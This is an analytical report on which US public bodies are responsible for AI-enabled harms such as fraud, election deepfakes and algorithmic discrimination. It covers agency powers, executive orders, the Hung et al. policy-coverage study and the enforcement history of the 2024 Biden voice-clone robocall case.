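# Which public bodies should be responsible for which AI harms

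## What it takes for a public body to be responsible for an AI harm

People use artificial intelligence (AI) to defraud, harass and deceive one another, and officials worry that they will also use it to make biological weapons or to attack power and water systems. Ordinary administrative law mostly determines which public body has to deal with such a harm. The United States has no general AI regulator. Congress has instead given dozens of agencies power over particular kinds of conduct, such as advertising, telephone calls, campaign money or banking, and most of the statutes are older than the tools people now use to break them. Fraud committed with a cloned voice is still fraud, so an existing agency can usually claim the case. Often several agencies can, and then it is unclear whether any of them will take it, which is one reason some lawmakers want a new agency for AI.

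### The agencies and their tools

A public body may be able to write binding rules, investigate, sue in a civil court, prosecute crimes, or help victims contain an emergency. Very few can do all five. Investigation matters for AI because companies keep their data, algorithms and internal decisions secret. Sharma and Rozenshtein argue in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (2024) that an agency with subpoena power need not wait for a whistleblower or an injured person with standing to sue. Bodies without such powers work through standards and advice, which firms can ignore.

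The American bodies that come up most often are these:

- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers and competition, chiefly by investigating companies and suing them under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the rules for telephones and broadcasting and issues penalty orders against those who break them.
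- The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers federal campaign finance law and enforces it by civil means.
- The Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes, which the FBI investigates, and represents many other agencies in court.
- The bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) examine banks, while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes rules on consumer payments and loans.
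- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps the operators of power grids, pipelines and hospitals to prevent cyberattacks and recover from them, mainly through advice.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests AI models and has no enforcement power.
- The Department of Health and Human Services funds medical research and, with the Agriculture Department, controls who may hold the most dangerous pathogens.
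- State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, sue under their own consumer protection laws and under some federal ones.
- The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress.

### Five conditions for owning a harm

"Owner" here means the public body that others expect to act first on a kind of harm, and that has to answer for it if nobody acts. Ownership requires more than jurisdiction, since six agencies may have jurisdiction over the same fraud while each assumes another is handling it. An owner also differs from a lead agency, which a president or a legislature formally names to coordinate the others on a shared problem, but which may have no power to stop anyone from doing anything.

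To be responsible for an AI harm, a public body needs a statute that covers the conduct, jurisdiction over the person or firm involved, a way to learn about incidents, the capacity to act on them, and a remedy that stops or repairs the harm.

A statute can cover an AI harm without mentioning AI. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans most calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has agreed to them. In February 2024 the FCC ruled in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words. No commenter disagreed. But an agency's interpretation now carries less weight in court. In 2024 the Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which judges deferred to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes. In 2025 it held, in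 a junk-fax case under the same Act, that trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation.

A statute can also cover a harmful act but not the party that committed it. The FTC Act, for example, largely excludes banks, telephone carriers acting as carriers, and most non-profit bodies from the FTC's authority. AI involves more parties that a statute could leave out. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts seven stages at which a legislature could intervene, from chip designers through model developers and the firms that build applications to end users. An agency with power over the end user often has none over the developer of the model that the end user relied on.

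Agencies learn of incidents from complaints, from reports that firms must file, and from their own investigations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends passing reports of AI incidents to agencies that already have authority in the relevant field, but says this works only if those agencies have the staff to read them. It adds that an agency also benefits from reviewing its existing powers against the risks, because it will find out where those powers fall short.

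Capacity means staff, money, expertise and, for a commission, enough members to vote. Sharma and Rozenshtein describe many agencies as chronically underfunded and unable to match what technology companies pay AI specialists. The FEC has six seats and needs four votes to open an investigation, so vacancies can stop its enforcement even when the statute is clear.

A public body also needs a remedy, which is the condition people most easily take for granted. The FCC can investigate a caller, find a violation and issue a "forfeiture order", which looks like a fine but isn't binding. For that reason, the Supreme Court in June 2026 rejected the objection that the procedure deprived companies of a jury. (Two years earlier it had stopped the securities regulator from imposing binding penalties for fraud in in-house proceedings.) The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains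 in *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) that a company that ignores an FCC order owes nothing until the Justice Department sues, within five years, and wins a fresh trial in which the FCC's findings carry no weight. No interest accrues in the meantime. The Justice Department may also decline to sue because it has other priorities or thinks the evidence is weak. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait, though it notes that a trial is expensive and that some commentators foresee little change. Either way, the FCC, the agency that knows most about robocalls, depends on the Justice Department to make an unwilling caller pay.

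### Four ways for responsibility to fail

When nobody acts on a harm, it is usually for one of four reasons. There may be a legal gap, where no statute covers the harm or no agency has the power to act on it. There may be an unused law, one that covers the harm but that the responsible body has not enforced. Public bodies may be in a turf conflict over which of them has the authority to act. Or the responsible body may lack the capacity to use its powers.

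The distinction matters because each problem needs a different remedy. Only a legislature can close a legal gap. More money and staff can fix a lack of capacity, but they don't help when an agency's leaders have decided not to bring cases. An unwilling agency and an understaffed one are hard to tell apart from outside, since neither files lawsuits.

People can also easily mistake a lack of AI-specific documents for a gap in the law. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compared 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026 with the views of 272 experts on how vulnerable each sector was. A language model had sorted the documents by the risks and sectors they addressed. The experts rated finance and health care as highly vulnerable, but the documents covered both comparatively little. However, the collection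 mixes enacted texts with proposals and mostly leaves out general laws, which contain much of the regulation of banks and hospitals. Hung and colleagues warn against treating thin coverage as proof of inadequate regulation. The count is a fair guide to what officials have been writing about, but a poor one to whether an agency already has the power to sue.

### Should several bodies share a harm?

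In *Functional Government in 3-D*, Camacho and Glicksman (2014) separate three choices that reformers tend to treat as one. A government can centralise authority in one body or decentralise it among many, give those bodies overlapping or distinct powers, and require them to coordinate or leave them independent. The paper's cautionary example is President Obama's 2012 proposal to merge six business and trade agencies into one department. The White House complained of duplication and poor coordination, but centralisation does not necessarily fix either. The new department's four divisions would also have had responsibilities that seemed to overlap.

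Camacho and Glicksman say two bodies overlap only when they perform the same function on the same subject. By this definition, some apparent duplication among federal bodies is a division of labour. For example, CAISI tests models and the FTC sues companies, so they do not overlap even when they are looking at the same product.

The argument for real overlap is that if one agency runs out of money, loses interest or comes under the influence of the industry it regulates, a second can act. It is also harder for an industry to capture several agencies than one. The argument is strongest where inaction would be very costly or the damage irreversible. There is some evidence that sharing responsibility can work. Aagaard's *Regulatory Overlap, Overlapping Legal Fields, and Statutory Discontinuities* (2011) studied six cases in which the federal agencies for the environment and for workplace safety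 had managed their overlap well, and found that they had used it to reduce the problems caused by gaps between their statutes. Because the study covers only successes by one pair of agencies, it does not show how often overlap succeeds.

One objection to overlap is that public bodies duplicate work and those they regulate have to comply twice. Bolder Advocacy's *Robocalling Rules* (2025), a guide for groups that want to make automated political calls, has separate parts on the requirements of the FCC, the FEC, the tax authorities and the states. The more troubling objection is that overlap may lead to less action. Camacho and Glicksman explain this with the legal scholar William Buzbee's idea of a "regulatory commons". When many bodies could tackle a large and widespread problem, each would have to spend its own resources working out a response but would get only limited credit for it, so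 each hopes that another will go first, and afterwards they can blame one another.

When two agencies share responsibility for a harm, one may act if the other fails to, or each may use the other as an excuse to do nothing. Camacho and Glicksman suggest that policymakers' view of which is more likely may depend on the history of the particular programme and problem, and on their general beliefs about how institutions behave. Camacho and Glicksman's own generalisations, which they call preliminary, are that research and the distribution of information usually benefit from being centralised or coordinated, while enforcement usually works better when several independent bodies do it. For AI, this would suggest having one body collect incident reports and several able to sue. The advice seems sensible, but it may not fully apply to AI because many of their examples come from environmental law,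 where the regulator tends to know which factory to inspect.

### A cloned candidate asks for money

Suppose several thousand voters in one state receive an automated call ten days before a primary. The call uses a clone of a Senate candidate's voice to ask each of them to send $50 to a bank account. The candidate knows nothing about it. The caller, whom nobody has yet identified, keeps the money.

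The FCC can act on the call itself. Calls to mobile phones required consent, which nobody had given. Landlines have less protection. FCC guidance allows up to three political robocalls to a landline in any thirty days without consent, but the message must open by stating who is responsible for it, and this one gives a false name. The FCC can also press telephone companies to trace the calls and stop carrying them, which is probably the fastest remedy available. It cannot get the voters their money back. If the caller had posted the recording on social media instead, the FCC would have had no claim under the 1991 Act.

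The FEC has a case here because the caller asked for money. Federal law bans two kinds of fraudulent misrepresentation. The FEC explained in *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) that one ban applies only to candidates and their agents, who may not pretend to speak for another candidate or party in a way that damages them. The other applies to anyone who pretends to speak for a candidate in order to solicit contributions, as this caller did. If the voice had only told people to stay at home, as a fake President Biden told New Hampshire voters in January 2024, the FEC would have no case under either ban unless the caller was a rival candidate or worked for one. Even Public Citizen, the advocacy group that had petitioned for a rule on deepfakes, conceded the "narrow reach" of this law. In September 2024 the FEC declined to write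 such a rule and instead approved an interpretive rule confirming that the bans apply whatever the technology. According to the FEC's text (2024), the interpretive rule binds neither the commission nor the public. The FEC must also try to settle a matter before it can sue, and ten days is not long enough to do that.

It is uncertain whether the FTC could act, although it seems the natural agency to handle a fraud, because Section 5 covers business practices. A firm that ran such calls for profit would be a plausible target, but a request for a political donation differs from the sales pitches that the FTC normally polices, and a genuine campaign committee would probably be outside its authority. The FTC could also investigate the company that supplied the cloning software, but it would have to show that the company's own conduct was unfair or deceptive.

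The Justice Department has the broadest statute, the federal wire fraud law. It covers schemes to obtain money by lying over interstate telephone lines or the internet, and it makes no exception for political fundraising. Prosecutors can also ask a civil court to halt a fraud in progress. They need a defendant and proof of intent to win a conviction, and if the caller is abroad, they may get neither until long after the election.

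Bank regulators can check whether the bank that received the money verified its customer's identity and reported suspicious transfers, but they have no authority over the caller or the voice. Federal rules require banks to reimburse customers for most of what a thief transfers out of their accounts, but the rules generally don't cover a voter whom the caller persuaded to send the money himself.

That leaves the state attorney general, who can sue over the call under the same 1991 Act and claim damages, as FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel noted when the ruling on cloned voices came out. By then, 48 attorneys general had agreed to work with the FCC on robocalls. State consumer protection law may add a claim for deception. More than half of the states also have laws on deceptive AI in campaigns, according to Curl and Rozenshtein, but these are harder to defend, since federal courts have blocked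 Hawaii's and California's for threatening protected speech such as parody. Acting against a voice clone that takes people's money is easier to justify than acting against a parody. Still, the attorney general acts for the residents of one state, and a court there needs jurisdiction over the caller.

Every part of this call is covered by some law. But the bodies able to stop it within days are poorly placed to recover the money, the department with the strongest penalties is likely to act last, and the statutes don't specify which of the six should take the case first.

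### Who has a claim to which harm

A claim in this table means only that a statute or a formal role gives the body some part in dealing with the harm.

| Harm | Federal bodies with a claim | State and local bodies with a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | FTC, Justice Department, FCC (for calls), bank regulators, Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Attorneys general |
| Harassment and sexual deepfakes | Justice Department, FTC | Attorneys general, local prosecutors |
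| Election interference | FEC, FCC (for calls and broadcasts), Justice Department, CISA | Attorneys general, election officials |
| Biological misuse | Department of Health and Human Services, Agriculture Department, Commerce Department (including CAISI), Justice Department | Public health departments |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure | CISA, Justice Department, CAISI, regulators of single sectors such as energy and water | Utility regulators, attorneys general |

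## 2019 to 2024: regulators say existing law already covers AI

The US government once set out to make a much fuller version of the table above. In February 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which required agencies with regulatory powers to review their authority over AI applications. The agencies first had to wait for instructions from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises federal spending and regulation. The order allowed 180 days for the instructions, but according to FedScoop, a news site on government technology, they took nearly 21 months. The office issued them on November 17, 2020, two weeks after Trump lost the presidential election.

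### An inventory that few agencies completed

The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (M-21-06, 2020) gave agencies until May 17, 2021 to submit a plan and post it online. Agencies were to fill in a template listing the statutes that let them regulate AI, the information on AI they already collected from companies, the AI uses within their authority, the existing rules that held AI back, and any regulation they were planning. The item on rules that held AI back reflected the office's broader instruction not to "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth" and to consider new regulation only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary.

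For a December 2022 white paper, Stanford researchers looked for the M-21-06 plans of 41 agencies and found five. They also checked 45 requirements in two executive orders and a statute on AI in government, and could confirm that agencies had met fewer than 40% of them. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* collects this and the university's other reviews of how agencies carry out presidential orders on AI.

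*Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, a June 2024 report by the think tank Center for American Progress and the policy group Governing for Impact, gives an even lower count: only the Department of Health and Human Services had complied. The two counts probably differ because some replies were almost empty. The Department of Energy's entire reply, *M-21-06* (2021), is a statement that the department "has no information in response".

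That answer may have been correct. Under the template, agencies had to list statutes that authorise regulations "specifically on the development and use of AI applications", and in 2021 there were hardly any. Section 5 of the FTC Act, the civil rights laws and the federal wire fraud law don't mention AI, so a lawyer who read the question literally could answer "none" for an agency with considerable power over AI. The empty replies are therefore weak evidence that the agencies lacked authority. The missing replies are better evidence that nobody was pressing agencies to respond, perhaps because a new president had taken office four months before the deadline.

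Agencies did much better when the budget office later asked how they would govern their own use of AI. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* counted 55 agencies that had published a plan or written statement about their AI use, including all 24 of the largest, though some gave much more detail than others. Nobody repeated the exercise for agencies' powers over private companies.

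### "No AI exemption"

By 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, some regulators were making the stronger claim that they already had the powers they needed and would use them. Four of them put this in writing that April: the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Justice Department (DOJ), the FTC and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against discrimination at work. They wrote in their *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices".

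Each agency gave examples. The CFPB had told lenders that the rules on refusing credit apply even when the technology behind a decision is too complex or opaque to explain. The Justice Department had told a federal court that the Fair Housing Act covers algorithms that screen tenants. The EEOC had explained how disability law applies to hiring software. The FTC had gone furthest, making companies destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected.

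At the press conference, FTC chair Lina Khan said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books", as NBC Bay Area reported. The other speakers were more careful. EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows called her agency's tools "pretty robust" for some of the problems, but said she did not want this to discourage Congress from doing more. Kristen Clarke, head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, wanted policymakers to study the issue further.

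The law firm WilmerHale wrote in *Four Federal Agencies Reaffirm Authority to Monitor Automated Systems for Unlawful Discrimination* (2023) that the agencies' statement broke no new ground, and read it as a tacit admission that Congress was unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law soon. The statement ends with a note that it creates no rights or obligations and is not enforceable. The agencies had described their powers accurately, but they had only promised to use them, and their successors were free not to. A year later a larger group signed a similar statement. The legal news site JD Supra lists the departments of Labor, Education and Homeland Security among the signatories.

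The British government had taken much the same position a month before the four agencies did, leaving AI to its existing regulators. Others that spring called for a dedicated AI agency.

### The 2023 order and its borrowed powers

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the most detailed attempt so far to divide AI work among existing American bodies. The Commerce Department got the largest share. It had to collect safety information from the developers of the most powerful models, write standards, and propose rules requiring cloud computing companies to identify their foreign customers. Homeland Security became responsible for risks to critical infrastructure. The Energy Department had to develop tests of whether models could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Justice Department had to bring together the government's civil rights offices,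 and the Labor Department had to write guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring. A new White House AI Council coordinated the work.

Presidents give orders to departments but have traditionally been reluctant to give them to independent regulators, so Biden only "encouraged" the FTC, the FCC and the CFPB to consider using their powers.

Most of the tasks were reports, guidelines or proposed rules with deadlines, so it was fairly easy to check whether a department had done its part. It was harder to find out who would be responsible for dealing with a particular harm. The Center for American Progress notes that the order promised the government would enforce existing consumer protection laws against AI fraud. But the order named no agency to lead on fraud.

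An executive order also cannot create powers that Congress has not granted, so Biden had to rely on older statutes for his order's two most demanding provisions. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for the national defence, to collect information from AI developers. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual basis for economic sanctions, to propose checks on foreign cloud customers.

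### How far old statutes stretch

In mid-2024 the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact did some of the work that M-21-06 had asked of the agencies. They covered the White House, the departments of Labor and Education, the housing regulators and nine financial bodies. They left out the FTC and the Commerce Department, which they described as already making progress. For each body they looked for powers that could support a practical step on AI, and they made more than 80 recommendations.

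The report did not assess how likely each of its 80 recommendations was to survive a lawsuit, although it called this a necessary step before any agency acted. It also predicted that the Supreme Court would weaken or end the Chevron doctrine, which the Court did later that month. The recommendations are therefore best read as arguments an agency could try. Some would presumably win in court, but the report doesn't identify which.

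In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, paid more attention to the legal risks. They asked a harder question, whether the government could track and license AI chips, the training of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) and the release of those models without a new statute. They concluded that it could not do all of this, then ranked the existing powers that might achieve part of it. The first five powers in this table are among those they found promising, and the last two are not.

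| Power | Possible use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Make developers report on training and safety tests | Officials have mostly used it for one-off surveys |
| Export Administration Regulations | Require a licence to export chips or some software | They generally exempt software that anyone may freely download |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Check or block dealings with foreigners | It needs a largely foreign threat and exempts "informational materials" |
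| Conditions on federal funding | Make safety checks a term of government contracts | A company can turn down the money |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Sue over careless development or release | Courts might not accept that this is unfair to consumers |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Seize or close computers in an emergency | No president has ever used it, and it may not cover AI |
| Atomic Energy Act | License models able to produce nuclear weapons data | It could violate freedom of speech |

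The 2023 order's use of the Defense Production Act caused the most argument. Section 705 of the Act lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Critics, including Republican officials and some industry lobbyists, objected that the Act is about producing things and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues thought both objections were weak, because Section 705 does not require an emergency and they considered safety testing to be as much a part of manufacturing as injection moulding.

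They were more troubled that the Commerce Department had used section 705 mainly for one-time surveys of particular industries, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Biden wanted companies to report "on an ongoing basis", in peacetime and with no end date. No court ruled on the question before President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

Section 5 matters more for the harms in this report, because the FTC can use it against ordinary companies without invoking national defence. A practice is "unfair" if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Section 5 mentions neither AI nor data security. But the FTC argued in a series of lawsuits that poor data security was unfair, and most of the defendants settled, agreeing to better practices and outside audits. Bullock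 and colleagues suggest that the FTC could use Section 5 in the same way for AI safety, one company at a time.

The FTC can also sue a firm that gives others the means to deceive people. It made that argument in 2019 against Devumi, a company that sold fake social media followers. In the earlier example of the cloned candidate, the FTC might be able to sue the supplier of the cloning software even if it never identified the caller. Such arguments become less convincing the further a harm is from consumer protection. Bullock and colleagues cite commentators who call Section 5 an "awkward tool" for dealing with weapons development, and they saw little sign in 2024 that the FTC wanted that responsibility.

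The two studies seem to disagree about how much existing law can do because they address different questions. A licensing system for frontier models would need new legislation, but using such a model to cheat a customer or reject a job applicant falls within areas that Congress regulated decades ago.

### Hiring and lending: the statutes stay, the enforcement changes

Discrimination is the best early test of the regulators' claim, because the four agencies chose it themselves and the law on it is unusually complete. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and separate statutes cover age and disability. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and the Fair Housing Act bans it in housing and mortgages. None of these laws exempts decisions made by software.

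These laws can cover two kinds of discrimination. "Disparate treatment" means treating people differently because of a trait such as race or age. "Disparate impact" means using a neutral-looking test that excludes far more of one group than another without a good enough reason. Disparate impact matters especially for AI because a hiring model may have no data on applicants' race and still learn to mark down graduates of certain colleges or residents of certain postcodes, and there may be no intention to discriminate that anyone could prove.

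Federal agencies brought a few cases before 2025, and the clearest were about treatment. The Justice Department alleged that Meta's algorithms had used sex and race to decide which Facebook users saw housing advertisements. In a 2022 settlement, Meta paid a penalty of about $115,000, stopped using one of its advertising tools and agreed to build a system to reduce disparities in who saw the advertisements. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC lawsuit. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants as a result. The case did little to test how the law applies to AI, because the alleged rule was a simple age limit.

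Private plaintiffs brought the harder cases, with some federal support. In the tenant-screening case that the agencies mentioned in their joint statement, renters sued SafeRent, which settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the company whose software many employers had used to screen him. Workday argued that the statutes did not cover it because it was not an employer. The EEOC filed a brief supporting the applicant, and in July 2024 the judge allowed the main claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. That theory is one way to hold a supplier liable under a statute that names the user of a tool but not its supplier, although the ruling comes from a single trial court at an early stage of the case.

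The government changed its approach to enforcement in 2025. In January, days after Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, the EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website. Trump also signed Executive Order 14179, which directed agencies to undo anything they had done under Biden's order that stood in the way of AI leadership. Executive Order 14281, issued in April, mattered more for discrimination because it directed every agency to "deprioritize" enforcing civil rights laws so far as they rest on disparate impact. In September the EEOC began closing its complaints that relied on disparate impact alone.

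The president could not repeal the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a worker whose complaint the EEOC closes may still go to court. The Workday case continued, and in May 2025 the judge let the age claims proceed on behalf of other applicants across the country. Agencies can still bring cases about intentional discrimination, so an employer that copied iTutorGroup's age limits would still risk being sued.

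Private lawsuits are a poor substitute for EEOC enforcement. A rejected applicant often doesn't know that software made the decision, let alone how it treated other applicants, and lacks the EEOC's power to investigate.

The law against disparate impact in hiring still exists but is not being used. The agencies have lost staff, but not using this law is also the president's written policy. It is less clear whether the law covers disparate impact in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not spell out disparate impact as Title VII does, and lenders have long faced such claims mainly because of the regulations under the Act. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to remove disparate impact from those regulations. If courts accept its new reading of the Act, a future CFPB might have no legal basis for bringing these cases.

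Enforcement was already limited before 2025. In the two years after their promise, the agencies used their powers in only a handful of AI cases, and some of their best examples were older than the promise.

### Counting documents

The government can stop enforcing a statute without repealing it, and can withdraw guidance without changing the law, so official documents are an unreliable measure of how well it deals with a harm. The largest attempt to count them is the September 2026 study by Hung and colleagues, most of whom are at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology or a Cambridge AI safety programme. They used 684 documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document on its coverage of 24 risks and 14 sectors, with 1 meaning no mention, 2 a brief mention, and 3 a clear description of what somebody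 had to do.

From these scores they worked out "breadth", the share of all documents that mention a sector, and "depth", the share of those mentions that earned a 3. The differences between sectors are large:

| Sector | Documents mentioning it | Share of those with detailed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 68% |
| Public administration | 392 | 69% |
| Information | 310 | 45% |
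| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 39% |

The 272 experts scored vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5. Finance got the top rating for 17 of the 24 risks, including fraud, yet only a fifth of the documents on fraud and manipulation mention the financial sector.

To compare the two, Hung and colleagues rescaled the ratings from 1 to 5 to run from 0 to 1, then subtracted the share of documents on a risk that also mention the sector. For fraud in finance, a rating of 5 becomes 1, and subtracting a document share of 0.2 leaves a gap of 0.8. They squared the gaps for all 24 risks, averaged them and took the square root, which gives extra weight to the largest gaps. A second version also lowers a sector's coverage if the documents treat it superficially. Finance and health care had the widest gaps in that version too.

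The ranking is more useful than the size of the gaps. Few documents are meant to cover every sector, so most sectors will look neglected on this measure, as the researchers acknowledge. Squaring also hides whether a sector gets too little attention or too much, and a minor bill that never passed counts as much as a major executive order.

The document counts could mislead a reader into thinking that discrimination is among the better-governed AI harms. Of the 684 documents, 87 mention unfair discrimination by AI, and 43% of those cover it in detail, one of the highest proportions for any risk. But the documents run to January 2026, nine months after Trump told agencies to give disparate impact a low priority. AGORA typically leaves out general laws such as Title VII and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which are the main laws governing this harm.

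Limited attention to a risk is more worrying when no older law clearly applies to it. Only nine documents mention the risks that arise when several AI systems interact, and just one discusses them in any detail. Hung and colleagues note that the law on who is responsible for the actions of AI agents is still underdeveloped.

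## 2024 to 2026: election deepfakes and the dispute between the FCC and the FEC

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in a clone of President Biden's voice, which a political consultant had commissioned. The message told them to save their vote for November and claimed that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump again. The case was an early chance to show that existing law could handle an AI harm.

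### A recording that cost $150

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how the call was made. The consultant, Steve Kramer, wrote the script, including "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. An acquaintance made the recording for $150 with ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software. Kramer wanted voters to see a local number, so he searched the FEC's public filings, found the treasurer of a group urging Democrats to write in Biden's name, and had the calling company display the treasurer's number. By 7:12 that evening the company had placed 9,581 calls.

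The FCC investigated the calls with the New Hampshire attorney general, the Justice Department, a task force of 51 attorneys general and the telephone industry's tracing group. They traced the calls from the carrier, Lingo Telecom, through two related companies, Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting, to Kramer. Officials interviewed him on February 29, less than six weeks after the calls.

Most robocall cases are harder than Kramer's. He lived in the United States, ordered the calls by email from a commercial supplier and talked freely about what he had done. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), a significant proportion of illegal robocalls, possibly most, come from abroad.

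Kramer and the companies then faced the FCC, the state and a group of private plaintiffs:

| Who acted | Against whom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FCC | Kramer | $6 million fine, which he refuses to pay |
| FCC | Lingo Telecom | $1 million settlement |
| New Hampshire attorney general | Kramer | Acquittal on all 22 charges |
| League of Women Voters (a civic group) and three voters | Kramer | $22,500 in damages, which he refuses to pay, and a ban on doing it again |
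| The same plaintiffs | Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting | A promise not to intimidate voters, and a plan to keep such calls off their systems |

### Why the caller has not paid

The FCC issued its ruling on cloned voices on February 8, 18 days after the calls, but it fined Kramer under a different statute. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 bans displaying a false number with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The ban applies whatever the caller says, although the FCC noted that a cloned voice can help to prove the intent. Kramer would have risked the same fine if he had hired a human impressionist, but the FCC would have needed another statute if he had displayed his own number.

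Kramer did not contest the fine when the FCC proposed it in May 2024, but after the FCC imposed it in September, he said he would not pay. An FCC fine is not binding until the Justice Department wins a trial, so he can wait. The department has until September 2029 to sue.

The Justice Department sometimes sues to collect the FCC's robocall fines. In January 2021, the FCC fined Scott Rhodes $9.9 million for making thousands of robocalls from false numbers. The Justice Department sued him eight months later and won the full amount in 2024. But the Congressional Research Service found that the department actively pursued only two of the nine robocall cases the FCC referred to it between January 2018 and November 2023. Often it could not find the callers, or it had more urgent cases.

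The FCC did better against the carrier, Lingo, than against the consultant. WBUR (2024) reported that the agency first sought $2 million from Lingo and settled for $1 million in August 2024. A carrier has a stronger reason to settle than a consultant, because the FCC can cut a phone company off from the American telephone network.

New Hampshire's attorney general charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. Kramer testified in June 2025 that he had meant to warn people about AI and considered the call his "one good deed this year". Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that his defence had little to do with the technology. The Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned the primary, so he argued that it was only a straw poll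 and that the voter suppression law did not apply. His lawyers added that the recording never named Biden and that Biden had not declared himself a candidate in New Hampshire.

The jury acquitted him on every count and did not have to explain why. But the defense's arguments would not be available in most elections, so the verdict is weak evidence of whether the state's laws can cover a deepfake.

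The private plaintiffs went to federal court, relying partly on the Voting Rights Act's ban on intimidating voters. The judge refused to dismiss the case in March 2025, according to a timeline by Free Speech for People, the legal group that helped bring it. The two calling companies settled and acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters", according to the League of Women Voters' statement on the settlement. Kramer never appeared, and in November 2025 the judge awarded each of the three voters $7,500 by default. Kramer said he had ignored the case because the jury had already acquitted him, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The acquittal was a poor reason to ignore the case, since a civil claim needs less proof than a criminal charge.

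The damages were small, but the judge also banned Kramer from doing the same thing anywhere in the country, and a court can punish him for contempt if he does. The calling companies' promise may matter even more, because the next consultant who uses a cloned voice will need a company to place the calls. Lingo's $1 million is the only sum in the table that anyone agreed to pay.

### The FCC proposes a label and the FEC objects

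Kramer had used the telephone, where the FCC's authority is clearest. Campaigns were also starting to put AI-generated voices and images into advertisements, over which the FCC and the FEC both had some authority. On May 22, 2024, FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel announced a plan to make political advertisers on television and radio disclose their use of AI.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, which advises broadcasters, the proposal would require a station to ask everyone who bought time for a political ad whether it contained AI-generated content. If it did, the station would have to say so on air just before or during the ad, and note it in its online file on political advertising. Cable and satellite services would have similar duties for their own programming.

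Sean Cooksey, the Republican chair of the FEC, objected by letter on June 3, before the FCC had published the text of its proposal. He wrote that Congress had given the FEC sole authority over the Federal Election Campaign Act, including its disclaimer rules for political ads. He relied mainly on *Galliano v. United States Postal Service*, a 1988 case in which an appeals court stopped the Postal Service from adding its own disclaimer requirements to mail soliciting political contributions.

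Rosenworcel had based part of her claim on the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002. Cooksey replied that only one provision of that Act concerned the FCC, and that it merely told the agency to compile information the FEC might need. He warned that the dispute could go to court. He also asked the FCC to delay any rule until after the November election, arguing that a change a few weeks before the vote would confuse campaigns and make broadcasters wary of running any political ads.

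On June 6, 2024, Ellen Weintraub, the FEC's Democratic vice chair, wrote to Rosenworcel in support of the plan. She pointed to another provision of the 2002 Act, which lets the FCC regulate certain disclaimers, and said she would defer to the FCC on the meaning of its own statute. She wrote that "no one agency currently has the jurisdiction or capacity" to deal with every aspect of AI in elections, and she wanted both agencies to write rules within their own fields.

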